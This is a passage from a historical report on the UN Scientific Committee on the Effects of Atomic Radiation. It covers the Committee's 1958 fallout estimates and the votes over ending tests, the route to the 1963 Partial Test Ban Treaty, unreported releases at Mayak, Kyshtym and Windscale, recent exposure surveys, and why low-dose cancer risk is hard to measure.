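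For this calculation the experts used a population of five billion and a different material, caesium-137, which spreads through the whole body and also irradiates people from the ground. The table compares the results with those for leukaemia and with natural radiation, assuming no threshold.

| Cases over all later years | From one year of natural radiation | From one year of tests at the higher rate |
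|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, milk diet | 6,800 | 820 |
| Leukaemia, rice diet | 6,800 | 4,920 |
| Major genetic effects, lowest estimate | 21,500 | 1,140 |
| Major genetic effects, highest estimate | 860,000 | 45,600 |

In the table, a year of tests adds only about 5 per cent to the genetic harm from a year of natural radiation, which supports the American officials who compared fallout with natural radiation. The comparison is much less reassuring for leukaemia in a population that lives on rice, because there the tests add over 70 per cent.

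The report also estimated cases per year. In May 1958, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, summarized the draft figures in the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. Under the most unfavourable assumptions, continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects every year. If tests went on indefinitely at the higher rate, the working paper's estimate of 820 to 4,920 leukaemia cases from each year's tests would eventually become the number appearing every year. The top of the draft's leukaemia range was therefore about six times the top of the working paper's, though both came from the same Committee.

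### Carbon-14

Nuclear explosions also release neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. Living things absorb it along with ordinary carbon. Its half-life is thousands of years, so the dose is spread over a great many generations, each of which receives very little.

Two scientists made this a public argument in 1958. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated in a Soviet journal that each megaton exploded would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. He stressed that "clean" bombs, which get most of their energy from fusion and leave less strontium-90, still produce carbon-14. Linus Pauling, an American chemist campaigning against the tests, argued in Science in November that carbon-14 would do more genetic damage in the long run than the rest of the worldwide fallout. Sakharov's article came out at about the time the Committee finished its report,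 and Pauling's five months later, so neither could have influenced the text much.

The Committee's experts had nevertheless worked through the same problem. Measurements showed that carbon-14 in the air had risen by 5 to 10 per cent since 1954. Most of what the tests had produced was still in the stratosphere, and nearly all of it would eventually pass into the sea and living things, which hold far more carbon than the air. They calculated that the lasting increase would be between a third and two-thirds of one per cent. The extra dose in any one year would be tiny, but over the 8,000 years that a carbon-14 atom lasts on average, it would total 0.4 to 0.8 mSv. The dose to the reproductive organs from all other worldwide fallout up to 1958 was about 0.27 mSv, so the working paper supports Pauling on dose.

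The experts did not convert this dose into cases. They left carbon-14 out of their table of genetic harm because most of the dose would arrive so far in the future that they found it hard to weigh against doses received within a lifetime. Their genetic constants would have given between about 9,000 and 690,000 additional cases from the tests up to 1958, assuming that the population stays at five billion for thousands of years and that medicine never learns to prevent the harm. Those assumptions gave them a reasonable case for keeping the figure separate, but leaving it out of the table also made the total harm look smaller. Sakharov thought that victims in the distant future should count like any others, which is a moral judgement that measurements of fallout could not settle.

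### The vote on ending tests

The sharpest dispute was over paragraph 54 of the final chapter. The Soviet delegation wanted the Committee to call for an "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". The proposal lost by ten votes to three, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a newspaper report from August 1958. Only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) voted with the Soviet Union. India and Belgium abstained.

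The timing made this proposal easy for Moscow to support. The IAEA notes that Moscow had announced a halt to its own tests on 31 March, just after completing a series. The United States was in the middle of a series in the Pacific when the Committee held its last session.

India made a narrower proposal, that the Committee describe nuclear tests as the main current source of the rise in worldwide contamination. The proposal failed, with five votes for, five against and five abstentions. Delegations did not just vote with their blocs. The United States, France, Brazil and Japan voted with India, Britain and Sweden were among those against, and the Soviet Union abstained.

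In the text it adopted, the Committee said that all steps to reduce people's exposure "will act to the benefit of human health". It gave two examples: avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine and industry, and ending "contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". It added that controlling these sources involves national and international decisions outside the scope of its work, and it did not tell any government to stop testing.

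This wording was a diplomatic compromise. Lodge's telegram shows that the State Department had considered a Belgian draft of the paragraph about a month before the final session and decided it was the best the United States could get. On this paragraph, at least, the American delegation was not giving only its scientific opinion. Lodge still expected people to read the text as a call to suspend tests. He noted that the United States could reply that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment, a defence that the word "contamination" left open. Sakharov's point about carbon-14 undermines that defence, since even a bomb with no fission products would leave some radioactive material behind.

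The report's footnotes gave the rejected Soviet and Indian proposals and showed how each country had voted, so a delegation could approve the report without giving up its position. In December the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, referred the Assembly to a footnote and said that the Soviet draft had been more forthright. But he also claimed that the Committee itself had found it imperative to stop contaminating the environment with tests.

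Rolf Sievert, the Swedish delegate after whom the unit of dose is named, told the same meeting that the disagreement over paragraph 54 was mainly about the Committee's terms of reference and that the Committee was unanimous on the science. His description fits the Soviet proposal, which was about policy. It fits the Indian proposal less well, because the Assembly had set up the Committee to answer questions like what the source of a rise in radiation was.

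### Candour and evasion

The Committee openly warned that it might be underestimating the danger, and urged "great caution", but also that it might be exaggerating. It said that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm and perhaps harm to the exposed people themselves. The working paper included the formulas and constants behind its numbers, so a critic could replace any of them and see how the results changed. The ranges were no wider than the evidence justified. Within months, Sievert reported new experiments that cast doubt on whether mutations increased in strict proportion to very small doses.

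But the total number of cases over all later years appears only in the working paper that the delegations had not accepted. The experts also did not estimate how likely their assumptions were to be correct, so a government could not tell from the results how much harm to expect. They described the results as "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge".

The report was also vague about the people who had received the most fallout. It mentioned the Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing vessel, but said there was not enough information about how such local fallout occurs or how much exposure it could cause. Doses close to the tests could not in general be calculated. Some of that uncertainty was real, since local fallout depends heavily on the wind, the rain and the height of the explosion, but the testing states also had measurements they did not have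 to share.

Because the ranges were so wide, governments could choose the part they liked, as Zorin and the American delegate did without misquoting the Committee. Zorin told the Assembly that continued tests could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. Over thirty years, that is 125,000 a year, well within the combined range of 9,000 to 320,000 in the draft that Lodge had seen. The American delegate gave no number of cases and emphasized that the estimates were tentative, with wide margins of uncertainty.

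Presenting both assumptions about leukaemia was therefore honest about the science, and it also spared the delegations an argument they might not have been able to settle. The Committee could have added a footnote saying how many of its members found each assumption more plausible, as it did with the votes on testing. That would have given governments some idea of how to weigh the two estimates without forcing any delegation to change its mind.

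## From the 1958 report to the test ban of 1963

On 5 August 1963, almost five years after the Committee's first report, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. UN officials have since given the Committee part of the credit. The reports of 1958 and 1962 "laid the scientific grounds" for the treaty, according to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006). Werner Burkart, a deputy head of the IAEA, said much the same at the Committee's fiftieth anniversary. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, credited the reports with large reductions in exposure worldwide. The words "impartial, dispassionate and scientific", which Lindee and colleagues attribute to Hans Blix, come from Annan's message.

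These were anniversary tributes that gave no evidence. The Committee could have helped by changing what leaders believed about fallout, removing a reason for them to disagree, or giving them common figures to negotiate with.

### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August 1958 | The UN releases the Committee's first report |
| 21 August 1958 | Experts from both blocs, meeting in Geneva since 1 July, finish their study of how to detect tests |
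| 22 August 1958 | The United States and Britain offer to suspend testing for a year if talks begin |
| 31 October 1958 | Talks open in Geneva; within days all three powers have stopped testing |
| April 1959 | President Eisenhower proposes a ban on atmospheric tests alone; the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refuses |
| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes atmospheric tests; the United States resumes underground tests that month and atmospheric tests in April 1962 |
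| 27 August 1962 | The United States and Britain present a draft treaty that exempts underground tests |
| September 1962 | The UN issues the Committee's second report, A/5216 |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| 25 July 1963 | Negotiators in Moscow initial the treaty |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign it |
| 24 September 1963 | The US Senate approves it by 80 votes to 19 |

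The first report appeared twelve days before the American and British offer, but it probably didn't prompt the offer. Eisenhower had proposed the Geneva meeting in April 1958, before the Committee's final session on the report. The IAEA recounts that the offer also depended on negotiations for an international control system, which was the subject of the Geneva meeting. But American diplomats knew what the Committee was about to publish, and Henry Cabot Lodge had warned in May that people would read it as a call to suspend tests. The report may have made it more embarrassing to keep testing without offering anything.

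The second report came too late to be the source of the treaty's form. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban three years before the report, and the 1963 treaty closely follows the August 1962 draft. Governments with a seat on the Committee knew the report's findings before publication, but they had already spent years discussing a partial ban.

### What the second report added

The Committee had more to measure in 1962. *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations*, a review in the British journal Atom, lists the subjects of that year's report, including strontium-90 in human bone, caesium-137 in food and in people, carbon-14 from tests, and doses from short-lived isotopes. The short-lived isotope iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and collects in the thyroid, so it mainly endangers children who drink fresh milk soon after a test. That danger returned when atmospheric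 testing resumed.

Governments had also tried to make the data easier to compare. According to the UN record of a 1959 General Assembly debate, one draft resolution asked the Committee to look into having member states collect and analyse samples of air, water, soil and food to uniform standards. Its sponsors expected some states to lack the equipment and hoped UN agencies would help. The proposal partly addressed India's complaint that the 1958 figures were too sparse for worldwide averages.

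The Committee's conclusions in 1962 were also firmer. It considered it prudent to assume that any dose, however small, might cause some genetic damage. It said that nobody had an effective way to prevent the harm from worldwide contamination, and that a final end to nuclear tests would therefore benefit present and future generations. In 1958 it had spoken only of ending "contamination", which could have allowed supposedly clean bombs. It now referred to the tests themselves, but still did not tell governments what to do.

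This shift in the Committee's language may reflect government policy more than the Committee's influence on that policy. The American and British governments had by then proposed an atmospheric ban themselves, so their delegates could easily accept the sentence.

### Who cited the reports

The clearest citation of the second report is in the General Assembly's resolution 1762 (XVII) of 6 November 1962. The Assembly expressed "the utmost apprehension" at the Committee's data, condemned all nuclear tests and asked for them to stop by 1 January 1963. It recommended that, if the powers could not agree on a complete ban by then, they immediately ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and suspend underground tests in the meantime. No state voted against the resolution, and the nuclear powers abstained. Governments were citing the Committee in public debate to put pressure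 on other governments, as Zorin, the Soviet delegate, had done with the first report in December 1958.

The *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water* doesn't mention the Committee. In the preamble, the three governments give general disarmament as their principal aim and say they also want "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The phrase resembles the Committee's wording of 1958, but by 1963 many people wrote about fallout in those terms.

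President Kennedy did not mention the Committee either when he defended the treaty on television on 26 July 1963. He conceded that the number of children and grandchildren with leukaemia or bone cancer might seem small beside natural hazards, but said that this was "not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. He was rejecting, on moral grounds, the comparison with natural radiation that American officials had long relied on. His argument still assumed that small doses do some harm. The Committee had accepted this for genetic damage in 1958, but American and British panels had done so two years earlier.

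Fallout was a secondary issue in the Senate, which spent much of the ratification hearings on whether the ban would weaken the American arsenal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the ban on four conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. Edward Teller, who had helped design the American hydrogen bomb, testified against the treaty and had long dismissed the danger from fallout. Congress knew about the Committee's work, since a 1962 hearing on fallout had included material on it, but senators also had recent American figures. In May 1963 the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president, had estimated doses in the wetter and drier parts of the country and concluded that fallout from all tests through 1962 fell far short of levels that would cause concern.

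### How views of fallout changed

The best evidence that the Committee changed minds concerns its own members. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi describes how the United States and Britain used their superior research resources to steer the Committee towards a reassuring conclusion, and how Japanese and Soviet scientists weakened their lead. Western members had persuaded the Committee to concentrate its fallout surveys on milk and dairy products. Japanese scientists checked the Japanese diet and found that brown rice was much more contaminated. Their delegation pressed the point with the Indian delegation, and reported to Tokyo that the two had stood together as rice eaters against the milk drinkers. As a result, the 1958 report included separate estimates for rice eaters. A panel of only Western scientists might have published just the lower figure, for milk drinkers.

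Higuchi argues that this new understanding of fallout influenced the decisions that led to the moratorium, but he describes a much wider struggle in which the morality of harming bystanders also mattered. Fazzi gives more weight to the American public. The biologist Barry Commoner helped start the Committee for Nuclear Information, which publicized the danger of strontium-90, and reports of contaminated milk led to nationwide surveys. In Fazzi's account, this pressure made Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recognize the "dire consequences" of testing for public opinion and led Eisenhower to announce the moratorium. In a history of test-ban negotiations, the US National Academies date the emergence of public opposition as a significant political force to the mid-1950s, before the Committee had published anything.

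The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council had also published studies in June 1956, both with reassuring estimates of genetic damage. The British panel calculated that if tests continued at the same rate, fallout would build up over about a century until the average person received 0.026 roentgens in thirty years, or 0.9 per cent of the dose from natural sources. But the British panel was much more worried than the American one about the cancer risk from strontium-90. According to Higuchi, advocates of arms control in both countries used this disagreement to demand a suspension of tests as a precaution, two years before the Committee produced an agreed report.

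During the moratorium, scientists and citizens in places such as Minnesota and Wales tested local food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. These measurements were more useful to local parents than UNSCEAR's worldwide averages. Officials had to admit that the scientific basis for their assurances was inadequate. In March 1959 a US senator released a Defense Department finding that strontium-90 stayed in the stratosphere for about two years, not the five to ten that the Atomic Energy Commission had assumed. The faster descent meant that more strontium-90 would enter the food of people already alive.

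### Agreement on the hazard, but not on common figures

The Committee's 1958 report helped remove one reason for governments to disagree about testing. The US government could still call the risk small, as the Federal Radiation Council did, but it could not repeat its 1955 claim that testing posed no threat to health without contradicting a report its own delegation had approved. The Soviet Union could not dismiss the same report as American propaganda. Governments that wanted a ban could cite a finding that scientists from both blocs had accepted.

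This agreement did not resolve the main dispute between the three powers from 1958, which was over how to detect violations of a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, after its scientists had accepted the first report, and the United States followed. A government could agree with the others about the hazard and still test if it thought the military gain was worth some harm.

There is little sign that the negotiators used the Committee's numbers as shared figures. The treaty bans every explosion in the three environments, whatever its size, so its drafters did not need to agree on a safe dose or a tolerable number of cancers. A treaty that set each country a yearly fallout quota would have needed such figures, and the Committee's wide ranges would have been hard to use.

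The Geneva conference of experts influenced the test-ban talks more directly than the Committee ever did, but this also made the talks more vulnerable to new data. Its scientists, from four Western and four communist countries, were asked whether a control system could detect violations. On 21 August 1958 they announced that it could. They proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships, and expected the system to detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful events. These numbers became the starting point for the negotiations. They caused trouble almost at once, because data from American underground tests that October indicated that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Soviet negotiators suspected that the new data were an excuse for sending in more inspectors.

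### Inspection, proliferation and Cuba

By early 1963 the dispute over a complete test ban had narrowed to the number of inspections. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year on its territory, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections, since each side could detect most atmospheric tests from outside the other's borders. Improved detection helps to explain why an atmospheric ban was feasible, but detection was still too limited for the negotiators to get a complete one.

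Kennedy also feared that nuclear weapons would spread, and said in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a settlement over Germany, since West Germany's signature helped confirm that it would not build a bomb. On this reading, fallout was at most a popular reason for a treaty that governments wanted on other grounds. But the treaty was a weak barrier to the spread of weapons because France and China refused to sign it. A United Nations legal history of the later comprehensive ban mainly credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with preventing the spread that Kennedy feared.

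The missile crisis of October 1962 best explains the timing of the test ban. The West had already proposed a draft treaty, and after the crisis Khrushchev became willing to accept something like it. He and Kennedy had come close to nuclear war and wanted an agreement they could reach quickly. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, whose delegation was in Moscow for unsuccessful talks just as the treaty negotiations began. Fallout still mattered, because it had helped make an atmospheric ban an obvious candidate for such an agreement. Andrei Sakharov recalled urging the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons programme to revive the idea in 1962.

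### Why underground tests remained legal

A government worried mainly about fallout would have good reason to exempt underground tests, which keep most of their radioactive material in the rock. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, the treaty also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. That clause makes little sense unless fallout was one of the drafters' concerns.

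But the exemption for underground tests suited the weapons laboratories too. Higuchi found that American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing to contain fallout without giving up tests, and that Soviet scientists had also developed it. The exemption also meant that the Soviet Union did not have to admit foreign inspectors. Concern about fallout alone would not explain why the treaty bans tests in outer space, including explosions too distant to expose anyone on Earth.

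Higuchi considers the rule against fallout robust because it put pressure on France and China to end atmospheric tests, and because the states that openly acquired nuclear weapons after China have tested only underground. He also points out that underground testing hid the arms race's damage to health and the environment from the public, and that the treaty did nothing to draw attention to the people earlier tests had harmed.

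## Releases that governments did not report

The 1963 treaty dealt with contamination that every country could measure for itself. The plants that made plutonium for bombs also released radioactive material, but most of it landed nearby, in the country that ran the plant. UNSCEAR has no inspectors and works from published studies and the figures that states send. These were enough to estimate worldwide fallout quite well, even though the testing powers kept many of their secrets, but for decades the Committee had no official account of some of the period's worst local contamination.

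### Sticky film, steel pots and soil

The early American fallout survey relied heavily on gummed film, a sticky sheet that stations left outdoors to catch dust and rain and then sent to a laboratory. The method was simple enough for the United States to use at many stations, according to the United States Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958). The Commission's New York laboratory used the films to map the strontium-90 that had built up across the United States and the world by June 1957.

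The film picked up the whole mixture of radioactive fragments from a nuclear explosion, so the laboratory had to calculate how much of it was strontium-90. That share grows as the short-lived isotopes decay, so the result depended on the age of the debris. By 1958 tests were so frequent that one film could hold debris of several ages, and the laboratory preferred chemical analysis wherever it could get it. Steel pots with an opening of about a square foot collected a month's fallout at a time, starting in New York in early 1954. Soil held all the fallout that had come down since testing began, but it took a long time to analyse, and samples from the same area could differ. Very few direct measurements of strontium-90 were made before 1954, so the record is weakest for the first years of testing.

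Laboratories in different countries also varied widely in competence. The United States Atomic Energy Commission helped UNSCEAR by training laboratory staff and supplying standard materials. If two laboratories analyse the same material and get different answers, at least one has a faulty method. British results for strontium-90 and caesium-137 generally agreed with American and Canadian ones for the same periods.

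Agreement between three allies is better evidence that their chemistry was sound than that they were candid. The stronger safeguard was that other members could take their own samples, and some countries began monitoring only after the Committee was set up. If American officials had understated the strontium-90 in Japanese soil, Japanese scientists could have tested the soil and shown that the figure was too low.

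### Checking the testing powers' figures

Decades later the Committee could compare the fallout with the testing powers' own records. After governments released more information, its 1993 report raised the number of atmospheric tests by more than 20 per cent, from 423 to 520. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to the Committee's 2000 report, puts the total at 543. The Committee still considered its earlier estimates of the worldwide dose valid. It had based them on strontium-90 measured on the ground, so it did not need to know how many bombs had produced it. The missing tests also can't have added much strontium-90, since explosions above one megaton accounted for over 90 per cent of the energy from fission, the splitting of atoms that creates it.

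The annex contains the figures for a rough check:

1. From the governments' lists, the Committee estimated that all atmospheric tests together released 189 megatons of energy from fission.
2. Debris from about 29 megatons came down near the test sites or in the surrounding region, which leaves 160 megatons to spread around the world.
3. Measurements show that 604 petabecquerels of strontium-90 came down worldwide (a petabecquerel is about 27,000 curies). A megaton of fission makes 3.9 petabecquerels, so this corresponds to 155 megatons.
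4. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the strontium-90 had decayed before landing. Allowing for that brings the figure to about 160 megatons.

The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because governments had mostly published the total energy of each explosion without the share from fission, and the Committee had to estimate that share using assumptions it called somewhat arbitrary. Still, if a government had concealed a large part of its testing, other countries' soil would have contained more strontium-90 than the listed tests could have produced. China's tests were late and well spaced, so scientists could estimate their fission energy from debris in the stratosphere without relying on Chinese figures, though the results were not entirely consistent.

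### Why intelligence services wanted the same samples

Rain collected over a short period contains short-lived isotopes, which a laboratory can use to estimate the age of the debris. The age helps show which isotopes people are taking in, which matters for a health study, and it also gives an intelligence service the approximate date of an explosion. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 from radioactive dust its aircraft had collected over the Pacific. American law had restricted the sharing of nuclear information with foreign countries since 1946, but by 1948 the AEC was working with Britain and Canada on geophysics and meteorology because all three wanted to follow the Soviet programme.

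The military interest gave governments a reason to pay for instruments and collecting stations that a health ministry might never have afforded. But it also gave them a reason to withhold results, because a rival who saw what a network had detected could work out what it had missed.

This did little to help people living near an explosion. The American survey covered long-range fallout but not fallout near the test sites. When a bomb exploded at the surface, about half of its strontium-90 fell locally or in the surrounding region, where the testing state usually controlled access. The Committee could average the dose from the other half over the world's population without learning what doses people near the explosion had received.

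### Mayak and Windscale

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. From 1949 to 1956 it discharged liquid radioactive waste, usually estimated at two to three million curies, into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drew water. Most of the waste went in during the first few years. The authorities eventually had to move several thousand people out of around 20 villages, according to a history of Soviet radiation biology from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

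On 29 September 1957 a chemical explosion blew up a tank of liquid waste at Mayak. It is usually called the Kyshtym accident, after the nearest town on the map. The explosion released about 20 million curies. Most of this fell on the site, but about two million curies drifted further and contaminated a long strip of the Urals. The government evacuated some ten thousand people and burned their houses, according to EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion*, while many smaller communities went on using local water. In 1967 wind spread more radioactive material from a lake that the plant used for waste. Deseret News' *Was '57 N-blast in Urals worse than Chernobyl's*, a 1991 press report, quotes the Soviet medical specialist Anatoly Tsyb, who estimated that the three releases had affected more than 400,000 people.

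Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers at Windscale in north-west England found a fire in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. About 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Because iodine-131 collects in milk, the government banned milk from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometres, a ban it had to announce publicly. But Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, published only a summary of the inquiry, partly because he feared that the full report would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The full report came out in 1988. The fire also released polonium-210, which British officials left out of their estimates of the health effects until 1983.

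| Event | Release beyond the plant | Who knew early on | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa River, 1949–1956 | Two to three million curies in liquid waste | Soviet authorities | From about 1990 |
| Kyshtym explosion, September 1957 | About two million curies | Soviet authorities, later the CIA | An émigré's account in 1976; Soviet papers by 1989 |
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | 20,000 curies of iodine-131, with other isotopes | The British public, within days | A summary in 1957; the full inquiry report in 1988 |

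The totals in curies are a poor guide to harm, because the isotopes differed and so did the ways people took them in. By that measure, though, the public heard about only the smallest of the three releases. Britain was more open than the Soviet Union, but it also had less choice about disclosure, because its fallout got into milk sold in shops and instruments on the European continent detected the cloud. The debris from Kyshtym fell inside the Soviet Union, far from any border, at a time when stations everywhere were picking up material from bomb tests. Nobody abroad could collect a sample there, much as nobody outside an AI company can inspect its internal records without permission.

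### How the news got out

The Soviet Union had a seat on UNSCEAR throughout, and its delegation contributed to the Committee's first report, which was less than nine months from completion when the tank exploded. The CIA also learned of the accident and did not make it public. American delegates may never have heard about it, but their government withheld damaging information about its main rival from a committee on which both sat. Rival delegations can correct each other's omissions only if their governments share what they know and let the delegates use it.

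The first published account came from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, in 1976. He later supported it with Soviet ecology papers that described contaminated lakes and animals without explaining the cause. Soran and Stillman, in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, called the affair an intelligence puzzle of almost 25 years. They worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and knew far more than most people about plutonium production. They accepted that the area was contaminated but completely rejected Medvedev's correct claim that a waste accident was the cause. The open literature had been enough to get close to the truth, but not to convince every expert.

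According to Bellona, an environmental organization, the official version emerged almost by accident when the Soviet government included details in a report on Chernobyl. At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in November 1989, Soviet specialists presented papers on the 1957 explosion. Norway's radiation authority, DSA (2008), says confirmation of Mayak's activities and releases was published in the early 1990s.

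The Committee first published information on exposures from military nuclear plants in its 1993 report, 36 years after the two accidents of 1957 and 44 years after Mayak began discharging waste into the Techa. The annex of 2000 has separate sections on the weapons plants of the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The Committee could find out least in the early years, when, according to the annex, governments were building up their arsenals and discharges were greatest.

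Even then, these releases would have been easy to overlook in the Committee's main figures. Gonzalez, in *Global levels of radiation exposure*, an IAEA summary of the 1993 report, compares the world's dose from atmospheric tests with 2.3 years of natural radiation. He notes that the figure excludes the production of weapon materials. Including it might not have changed the number much, because a world average makes even severe local contamination appear very small. If each of the 21,400 people whom researchers later studied along the Kyshtym trace had received 100 mSv, their doses would average 0.0007 mSv per person over a world population of three billion.

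### The survey of 2007 to 2022

Most of the missing data today concern ordinary exposures, and secrecy is only part of the reason. The secretariat has long gathered figures by questionnaire. In 2004 it asked designated officers in member states about medical and occupational doses, natural sources, and releases from power and reprocessing plants, according to *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation Survey 2004* in the data catalogue GHDx. For its newest estimate of public exposure, published in early 2026, the Committee asked for data from 2007 to 2020 and reviewed literature up to 2022. The UN Information Service reported that the Committee had data from 53 countries by 2023 and that its chair asked for more, especially from Africa, Latin America and Asia.

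The 61 countries that eventually replied to the survey sent 183 files, according to Simon-Cornu (2025) in *Travaux de l’UNSCEAR en vue de l’évaluation des expositions mondiales du public*. She is France's contact person for the survey, and France sent five files with thousands of values. The experts also went through 4,131 articles and took data from international organizations. The table shows why the average natural dose rose from 2.4 mSv a year, a figure the Committee had also given in 1993, to about 3.0 mSv.

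| Source of natural dose (mSv a year) | 2008 report | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Radon and its decay products | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Thoron (a short-lived form of radon) and its decay products | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Food and drink | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Soil and rock, from outside the body | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Cosmic rays | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Total, rounded | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The Committee attributes the change to better methods and more varied data, and does not claim that people are receiving more radiation than before. Its radon estimate now uses measurements covering over 60 per cent of the world's population, up from less than 40 per cent, according to UNSCEAR (2024). The estimate could change again. If the remaining 40 per cent averaged 1.0 mSv a year from radon, and the rest averaged 1.4, the world figure would fall to 1.24.

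The experts could estimate doses from some sources without figures from every government. They calculated the dose from cosmic rays with a model that combines altitude with a map of where people live. For food, they multiplied the amount of each type in typical diets by the radioactivity measured in it. The 2008 report had used measurements from the 1990s, and newer ones showed more polonium-210, which occurs naturally and is especially concentrated in shellfish. Molluscs make up about a third of one per cent of the food in the calculation by weight but contribute roughly 15 per cent of the dose from food, excluding potassium.

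The estimate also depends on the method. Simon-Cornu notes that the IAEA now recommends analysing whole diets, which gives 0.19 mSv a year from the same group of isotopes, compared with the Committee's 0.27. The Committee's earlier estimate was 0.14, so more than half of this rise would disappear if it changed its method.

Estimates for human-made sources depend more on what governments and operators are willing to report. The experts calculated doses from nuclear power using the discharges that states listed in the survey, and found that people near the plants generally received no more than a few hundredths of a millisievert a year. Civilian operators now monitor their discharges fairly completely, so that figure is probably sound. The Committee also judged the legacy of weapons production generally negligible for the public, apart from major accidents, but that judgment is harder for outsiders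 to check. Since 2008 researchers have updated dose estimates for test sites in the Marshall Islands, French Polynesia, New Mexico and Kazakhstan. UNSCEAR lists no such update for Lop Nor, where China tested in the atmosphere.

### What the Committee did about the gaps

UNSCEAR has mostly responded to missing data by making it easier for countries to reply. A 2022 strategy aims to widen participation and improve regional coverage, according to UNIS Vienna. In 2024 the Committee agreed to offer contact persons more training and asked the secretariat to look into questionnaires in languages other than English. These steps are sensible for countries with few radiation specialists and no spare staff, but they will not persuade a government that is deliberately withholding data.

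Inspectors might have found the Techa contamination, but no nuclear power would have let them near a plutonium plant in the 1950s. The Assembly had not even included UN monitoring posts in its 1955 resolution. The IAEA's inspectors, who came later, have the job of checking that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, not of measuring what military plants release into rivers.

The Committee could have done more with what it was allowed to read. Making plutonium requires dissolving used reactor fuel, which leaves large amounts of liquid waste. The Committee's scientists could have estimated how much waste a plant of a given size would produce and asked each government where its waste went. After 1976 they could have mentioned Medvedev's account and noted that the Soviet Union had provided no data to test it against. The Soviet delegation would surely have objected, and because delegations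 approve the reports together, it might have got the passage removed.

A less provocative option was to publish a table of every state that produced material for weapons, showing which had reported their discharges. Britain, France and the United States would have appeared in it alongside the Soviet Union, so Moscow could not easily have called it an attack. Readers would have learned that a low or missing figure for a military plant might mean only that its government had reported nothing, although the table would not have revealed the explosion at Kyshtym.

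## The dispute over low doses and projected deaths

Even if every government had reported every release, the Committee would have known only how much radiation people received. Estimating deaths from low doses also requires a figure for the risk per unit of dose at those levels, and that figure is partly an assumption.

### Why small doses are hard to study

Cancer is so common that a small increase is hard to detect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, cites an estimate that 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers (tumours rather than cancers of the blood). Suppose that N people each receive a dose of D sieverts, and that the risk is 5 per cent per sievert.

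1. Radiation causes 0.05 × D × N additional deaths.
2. About 0.2 × N people die of cancer anyway. Chance alone typically moves that total up or down by 0.4 × √N (one standard deviation).
3. For the additional deaths to stand out, they should be at least twice as large as that random variation, which requires N to be at least 256 ÷ D².

| Dose per person | People needed | Cancer deaths expected anyway | Additional deaths |
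|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 256 | 51 | 13 |
| 100 mSv | 25,600 | 5,120 | 128 |
| 10 mSv | 2.56 million | 512,000 | 1,280 |
| 1 mSv | 256 million | 51.2 million | 12,800 |

Each tenfold cut in the dose requires a study with a hundred times as many people. These numbers are optimistic, because they assume researchers know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation. Even if they did, a study of this size would miss the excess about half the time.

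A bigger study does not remove bias. At 10 mSv, the additional deaths are a quarter of one per cent of the cancer deaths that would have happened anyway. If the exposed group also smoked more than the comparison group, and this raised its cancer deaths by the same fraction, the study would report twice the true effect of radiation. If the exposed group smoked slightly less, the study might find no effect.

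### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The Life Span Study, which supplied most of the evidence for the 5 per cent figure, follows about 94,000 people who were in Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs exploded and about 27,000 residents who were away. Researchers identified the survivors through Japan's 1950 census and asked them where they had been and what had shielded them. Physicists calculated each person's dose from the answers. Japan's family registers record almost every death, so researchers lose track of very few people. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which Japan and the United States fund, now runs the study.

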